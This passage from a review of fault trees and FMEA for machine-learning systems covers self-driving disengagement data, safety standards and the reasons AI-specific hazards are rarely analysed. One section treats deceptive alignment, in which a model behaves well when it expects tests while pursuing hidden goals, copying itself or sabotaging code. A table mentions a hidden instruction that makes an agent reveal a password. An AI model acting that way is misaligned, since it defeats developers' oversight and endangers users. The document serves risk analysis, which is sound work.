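The simplest version assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. A company that expects nine disengagements a month would usually see between six and twelve. If failures come in clusters, perhaps because the cars spent one month on a difficult route, the counts vary more than this, which is called **overdispersion**. Overdispersion makes a trend more uncertain, because a few bad months near the start can make the later months look like steady progress.

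Waymo's estimated β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, but this is not statistically distinguishable from no trend. Under the Poisson assumption, the standard error was 0.011, which put the estimate nearly two standard errors below zero and would have been weak evidence of improvement. The variance was about twice what the model assumed, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, raising it to 0.016. The resulting 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%.

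Cruise's improvement remained after the same correction, as did a fall of about 14% a month at Pony AI, though Pony AI had only 43 disengagements. Zoox showed no clear change. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest decision for Waymo would have been to keep monitoring rather than report progress. This is a good example of how much an independence assumption can matter, though it is not evidence about Waymo's cars today.

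Systematic failures are one possible reason for such clusters. If a car has trouble with a particular junction, it will have trouble every time it goes there, so a change of route can add or remove a run of disengagements. Pan and colleagues suggest changes in the fleet and routes as other possible causes. The correction widens the uncertainty but does not explain the clusters, so an engineer would still have to read the individual reports to find out what to fix.

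Errors can also spread between modules within a car. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and work out the car's position. A model that allowed an error in one module to trigger errors in another fitted the results better than models that treated each module's errors as independent.

### Fault trees and FMEA for general-purpose models

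A general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice or plan a cyberattack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at the research organisation SaferAI, shows how the classical methods might apply to such models. One of its examples is an FMEA entry for **deceptive alignment**, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

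| Column | Entry, slightly shortened |
|---|---|
| Component | The system's alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback |
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment occurs |
| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | The system takes harmful actions that nobody asked for |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but not zero |
| Detection | Extremely low |

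The cause is the most useful entry because it gives developers something to change. The failure mode is less satisfactory. A model that is hiding its goals has a dormant fault, by the definitions used for the cracked solder joint, and it fails only when it acts on those goals. The ways it could act, such as copying itself or sabotaging code, need different safeguards, so they should have separate rows.

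The FMEA ratings are worse. On the usual scales, severity and detection would both be rated 10, the worst score. With an occurrence rating of 1, the risk priority number is 10 × 1 × 10 = 100, which is lower than the 108 for the flickering dashboard lamp. An occurrence rating of 3 would triple it to 300, and nobody has a failure record that shows which rating is right.

The same problem would arise at an AND gate that joins "the model is deceptive" and "tests do not reveal it". Suppose a company's tests miss 1% of ordinary harmful behaviour. Multiplying the probability of deception by 0.01 would be a serious mistake, because a deceptive model behaves well when it expects a test, so the chance that the tests miss it could be close to 1.

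Touzet and colleagues also sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its events include convincing fake media, a failure of human oversight to detect the fakes, targeting of persuadable voters, and amplification by recommendation algorithms. They join the first two with AND and the others with OR. On a literal reading, amplification alone would destabilise the election, because {algorithms amplify the content} is a minimal cut set. They presumably mean that the campaign always needs convincing fakes. Writing out the cut sets exposes this kind of ambiguity before anyone debates probabilities.

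*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, raises the more basic problem that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify failure modes in advance. According to the report, this assumption is reasonable for a nuclear plant but not for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment, because new abilities and uses keep creating new ways to fail.

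Analysts of nuclear plants don't foresee everything either, so the difference is one of degree. A fault tree requires less foresight than an FMEA in one respect, since the analyst can choose the top event without knowing all its causes. But each missing cause under an OR gate makes the calculated probability too low. Jackson and colleagues note that current risk models may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. The result is a lower bound only if the probabilities in the tree are not too high.

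Independence is also harder to check in a large risk model. Ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, and Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat the parameters as independent. In a cyberattack, for example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Missing causes and ignored correlations of this kind both make the system look safer than it is.

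### Which uses survive?

Model errors affect the structure of a fault tree least. An analyst can still work down from an unwanted event, find the minimal cut sets and ask what could cause all the events in one of them to happen together. Touzet and colleagues suggest using cut sets to choose which scenarios to quantify first. But the size of a cut set is a poor guide to its importance when it contains model errors. In the hardware tree, the actuator deserved attention first because its failure alone could disable the brakes. With two learned detectors whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the actuator contributes less than 0.2% of the risk, and nearly all the rest comes from the pair of detectors.

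A single probability is worth using only if somebody has measured how often the models fail together in conditions like those of actual use. That measurement is difficult but possible for the braking car. For deceptive alignment or a destabilised election, no comparable record exists, and a figure such as 3 × 10⁻⁵ would mostly reflect the analyst's guesses. Comparisons may still be useful because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, two risk models can disagree about the amount of damage but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most.

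Reporting bounds is more honest than reporting a single probability. If an analyst knows only that each detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, the chance that both miss the same obstacle is between 0 and 10⁻³. That range is too wide to justify approving a car, but testing the detectors together can narrow it. If they never miss together in 30,000 independent, representative demands, the upper limit falls to about 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence.

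Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a general version of this approach, which finds the worst result consistent with what testers have measured about agents working together. On data from a four-stage process, using 14 measurements instead of 10 narrowed the range by 86% and raised the guaranteed reliability from about 25% to 41%, which is still very low.

Fitting a standard model of how the failures depend on one another can give a tighter answer, but the answer is unreliable if the model has the wrong form. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that, in that case, more data narrows the range around a wrong answer and the range eventually excludes the true value. Copulas, which Touzet and colleagues recommend for correlated failures among AI agents, are one family of such models.

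For a general-purpose agent, an analyst can sometimes avoid estimating the model's errors. Suppose the top event is "the agent sends a payment that nobody approved", and the company's payment software is meant to block unapproved payments. An AND gate joins "the agent tries to send the payment" and "the software lets it through". The analyst can set the first probability to 1, which covers every reason the agent might try, including unforeseen ones. The probability of the top event is then at most the probability that the software lets the payment through. This bound holds only if the agent can't change the software, obtain someone else's password or otherwise make the block more likely to fail, so each of those routes needs its own branch in the tree.

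## Why do few studies analyse AI-specific assets or risks?

The claim that few studies analyse AI-specific assets or risks could mean a small number or a small share. The number is small in one body of literature up to 2023. Martinez and colleagues found only 24 sources on fault trees and FMECA for systems with AI components, so at most 24 of the papers they selected could have analysed training data, labels or weights.

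Little evidence supports the claim that only a small share of studies analyse AI-specific assets or risks. The published abstract by Martinez and colleagues doesn't state how many of the 24 sources examine AI-specific assets.

The claim that few studies analyse AI-specific assets or risks may be backwards for a neighbouring literature. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) cite eight works that adapt methods such as FMEA and STPA to the ethical and social risks of machine learning. They report that most existing studies concentrate on the model and its development, and pay little attention to the rest of the software or to society. They also observe that, outside fields such as self-driving cars, researchers have mostly discussed how hazard analysis could be applied and have rarely carried it out.

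The 2023 count of 24 papers is also out of date. Researchers have since published the ML FMEA and its follow-up, Campean and colleagues' function taxonomy, and the AI-FMEA for agents. These add noticeably to the count, but the literature is still small.

The evidence therefore best supports the narrower claim that few published studies trace a path from an AI asset, or a weakness in a model, to harm in a particular system. There are at least six possible explanations.

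### Standards start from the vehicle or machine

Safety standards usually start with a machine and the ways it could hurt someone, so an engineer who follows them might never examine the training data. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how engineers usually identify a system's hazards, rate the risks, choose safeguards, write safety requirements, and then design, test and monitor the system. FMEA is one of their basic tools. For software, they also analyse the code and trace each requirement to it. According to the report, such checks may not be enough for learned components, which would need more emphasis on techniques such as monitoring during use and measuring the model's uncertainty.

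*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that conventional standards have failed to address what is distinctive about machine-learning software. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), states that mature international standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, do not cover AI, and that some forbid its use. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

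TR 5469 does direct engineers towards AI assets. It calls for fault models (simplified descriptions of what can go wrong) that cover the data sets, the model and the learning process. It also briefly suggests a process FMEA to help find sources of bias in training. It uses the example of a person in a wheelchair to show how hard it is to specify every pedestrian that a car should detect.

An annex to TR 5469 describes fault trees as applicable to AI, provided the analysis also considers data engineering. However, the annex is for "Class I" technology, which engineers can develop and review under existing standards. The code libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I. A deep learning model is more likely to belong to Class II, which needs additional methods, or Class III, for which no adequate methods were known in 2024. In one worked example, a car's camera-based detector is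 in Class II. The annex therefore gives the least support for applying fault trees to the model itself, where failures are most specific to AI.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, called TS 22440, in several parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples, and comments on a draft closed on 11 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says the new work also covers how security threats can affect safety. The requirements in Part 1 could influence engineers more than the guidance in TR 5469 does.

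For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, partly supports this explanation because it leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. But it also devotes about six pages to the safety analysis of data sets and about six more to the safety analysis of the AI system, focusing on insufficiencies. A car company that follows the document can therefore no longer analyse only the vehicle. Annexes compare ISO 26262 with what machine learning needs and give an example of STPA. ISO (2026) lists two proposals from February 2026 for further parts, one on definitions and concepts and the other on general requirements.

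Railways are at an earlier stage. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, adds guidance on AI but leaves the standard's core requirements unchanged. Researchers working on a driverless train planned an analysis even without a standard. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) proposes component fault and deficiency trees, which cover malfunctions and the weaknesses of a system that is working as designed.

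Standards probably determine much of what companies analyse. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that regulation drives most professional hazard analysis, and its interviewees reported that formal methods were mainly used in regulated industries. But academics write many of the published studies, and they don't need a standard to decide what to examine. Analyses that start from the vehicle also don't have to stop there, since an engineer who traces the causes of "the car hits a pedestrian" should eventually reach the training data.

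### A wrong output as the only failure mode

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that a learned component can fail only by giving a wrong output. An analyst who accepts this might see no need to look inside the model.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner come close to this approach. They treat the model as an inherently "unreliable" module and look for safeguards around it, such as human oversight, monitoring and changes to the user interface. But they focus on these safeguards because earlier research had concentrated on the model and neglected them. They don't argue that the inside of the model is irrelevant.

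The wrong-output argument is also about failure modes, so it doesn't justify leaving training data out of the causes column. The National Academies describe a system that was supposed to distinguish bears from dogs but treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If every bear in the test images is also standing in snow, the system can score perfectly. An analyst would then have no wrong outputs to investigate, but may still notice the snow by examining the images.

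Practitioners seem to find analysing the model difficult rather than unnecessary. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reports interviews from the summer of 2022 with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA with the example of a car tyre, then asked how they would apply it to a system they knew. Some suggested listing the product's uses. Others suggested listing development steps, including annotation and training, which is essentially a process FMEA. Participants had more trouble dividing the model itself into functions, and one researcher explained that in larger models "the boundaries are not there anymore".

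Martelaro and colleagues heard a similar complaint from their interviewees, who found it hard to break a learned system into components and locate the source of a problem. This difficulty could discourage teams from doing an FMEA of the model's internal parts, but it is a much weaker obstacle to analysing the data, which they can divide by source, date or labelling method.

### Missing failure rates

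A researcher interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* said of future social harms that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". An occurrence rating for such a harm would be little more than a guess. Khlaaf also objects to using FMEA and fault trees on AI, partly because measured rates are lacking.

This is a better explanation for missing numbers than for missing analyses. Ceccarelli and Secci analysed camera failures without rating them, and engineers can draw fault trees for ordinary software without probabilities. A team can identify a gap in the training data and fix it without knowing how many accidents the gap would have caused.

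Some rates are easier to obtain for a learned model than for ordinary software, because developers routinely measure its errors on test data. They are less likely to know how many errors come from a particular cause, such as careless labelling, or how often the model will fail in actual use. The interviewee was talking about a new product's effects on society, which are even harder to estimate because testers can't count them the way they can count a pedestrian detector's misses on 10,000 images.

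### Separate professions

Hazard analysis of an AI asset requires an understanding of both the model and how the whole system can cause harm. Different people often have these two kinds of knowledge, and they may not talk to each other much.

None of the 30 participants in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* had expertise in safety or reliability engineering. A product manager said that FMEA and STPA were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and that companies would need new kinds of staff and different incentives. Product teams earned credit for launching features, and risk assessment could delay a launch. At some companies, ethical review was optional.

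A second product manager didn't know whether the research team or the product managers should check that a data set used for adversarial testing was representative. An AI asset like this data set might go unanalysed because nobody is responsible for checking it. An FMEA needs to consider both harm and failure, but the same manager said that sociologists tended to think about harm while engineers thought about failure.

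Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people whose work involved the hazards of complex systems. A systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from the safety team because they considered its members not "technical enough". Another interviewee's company left a designer out of discussions about hazards because the designer's job title did not include AI. Only one of the eight described a formal process that their company tracked. An interviewee who taught software engineering covered fault trees in class but saw no evidence that students used them afterwards.

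Some of these problems come from a lack of time and money as much as from separation. One interviewee had developed a new hazard analysis method, but the company found it too complicated for its schedule. Another company knew about specialist software but would not pay for it, so the team used spreadsheets.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner likewise describe FMEA and STPA as "rarely adopted" and blame the time they take and developers' lack of safety expertise. Their position paper relies on earlier research and contains no new data on adoption, so it is not independent confirmation. To illustrate their proposed remedy, they used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails, and identified 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. They merged similar hazards, which left 50, and explored safeguards for only three. If listing hazards becomes quick and cheap, most of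 the remaining work is deciding which ones matter, and that still requires people who understand both the product and the model.

The interviews are good evidence that the professions were separate in some companies in the early 2020s, but weaker evidence about carmakers, where safety engineers have more authority. Heyn (2023) interviewed both functional safety specialists and machine-learning developers for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, so in that field the two professions at least face the same questions about data. The lack of interest may also be less entrenched than the product manager's comment suggests, because interviewees in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would provide useful structure, and many already knew of similar procedures.

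When the professions do work together, they can produce analyses of AI assets. The ML FMEA, which Torc's engineers wrote with an employee of TÜV Rheinland, is only one example, but it is consistent with this explanation.

### Access to data and weights

A university researcher can't inspect the labels of a private training set, and even a carmaker may depend on others for data and models. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), a study of the Swedish car industry, included interview questions on how companies develop models with partners and suppliers and how they communicate what they expect of the data.

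There is some evidence of secrecy. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people to get eight interviews, and two participants asked to see the questions first so they could get approval to answer. The researchers suspect that possible liability made people reluctant to discuss known risks. Some organisations had discouraged staff from looking for hazards, to avoid being culpable for any that were found.

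Companies may also analyse AI-specific assets or risks but keep the results secret. One interviewee had worked for a company that invited employees to submit papers on possible failures, and paid them a bonus if a failure they had described later happened. Those papers may contain the kind of analysis that is rare in journals, but a literature review would not find them.

However, lack of access is a weak explanation for the scarcity of analyses. The people interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* worked inside the companies, and some built data sets themselves, yet FMEA was foreign to much of their working culture. Outsiders can also do useful work with public information, as Ceccarelli and Secci did. Access to weights would not necessarily help with a process FMEA, because weights don't show who wrote the labelling instructions or which images the data team forgot to request.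 The interviews document reluctance to share information but include no case of an outside analyst who planned an FMEA and gave up for lack of access.

### The same failures under other names

Researchers have studied AI-specific failures extensively, but often without calling the work FMEA or fault tree analysis. Mauri and Damiani, for example, presented their FMEA of AI assets as threat modelling, and Morozov and colleagues' search excluded any paper with the word "threat" in its abstract. An exact search for "fault tree" would also not match "component fault and deficiency tree".

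Much of this research could fill part of an FMEA worksheet. The examples below are illustrative. Red teaming means having testers act as attackers.

| Research | What it could contribute | What the analyst would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness testing | Fog makes a detector miss more pedestrians | Whether the car would still stop in time |
| Fault injection | Wrong labels in training raise the miss rate | How often staff make this mistake, and which pedestrians it endangers |
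| Threat modelling | An attacker could alter the labels | Whether tests before release would reveal the change |
| Red teaming | A hidden instruction makes an agent reveal a password | What someone could do with the password |

Research often stops at the right-hand column. The National Academies report that, on an established benchmark called RobustBench, models have not reached much more than 70% accuracy under attack. An engineer filling in an FMEA worksheet can't determine the danger to a pedestrian from that figure alone, because the car might have a radar that catches the model's mistakes, or the attack might require access to the image that nobody on the street would have.

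Khlaaf similarly criticises published lists of AI harms for not showing how a harm would arise in a specific system, what it would lead to or how likely it is. Khlaaf blames this partly on silos between professions, and thinks AI researchers have borrowed FMEA, threat modelling and red teaming without the wider process each belongs to.

There are exceptions, such as Ceccarelli and Secci's driving simulations and Pai's aircraft fault tree. A broader search would therefore find many more studies of how models fail, and some that trace those failures to system-level harm, but probably too few of the second kind to remove the shortage.

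### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

Standards bodies acknowledge the gap in the standards, and two interview studies describe the separation of the professions. How much either has reduced the number of published analyses is conjecture, since nobody has tested that directly.

The explanation about names is partly documented, in that the search terms that exclude relevant papers are on record but the number of papers they exclude is not. Missing failure rates are a problem for anyone who wants a quantitative result, though analysts have shown that they can work without one.

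The other two explanations are mostly conjecture. There is no direct evidence that companies' secrecy about hazards has stopped outsiders from analysing AI assets. The argument about wrong outputs is the least convincing, because it is no reason to ignore what causes them.

The main reason is probably the separation of the professions, because it fits the pattern in the literature. Machine-learning researchers have studied poisoned data, unfamiliar inputs and altered images in detail, and safety engineers have long traced how a component's failure leads to an accident, but few studies combine the two kinds of work. Better standards would give safety engineers a reason to examine the training data, but the engineers would still need help from people who know how the model learned from it.
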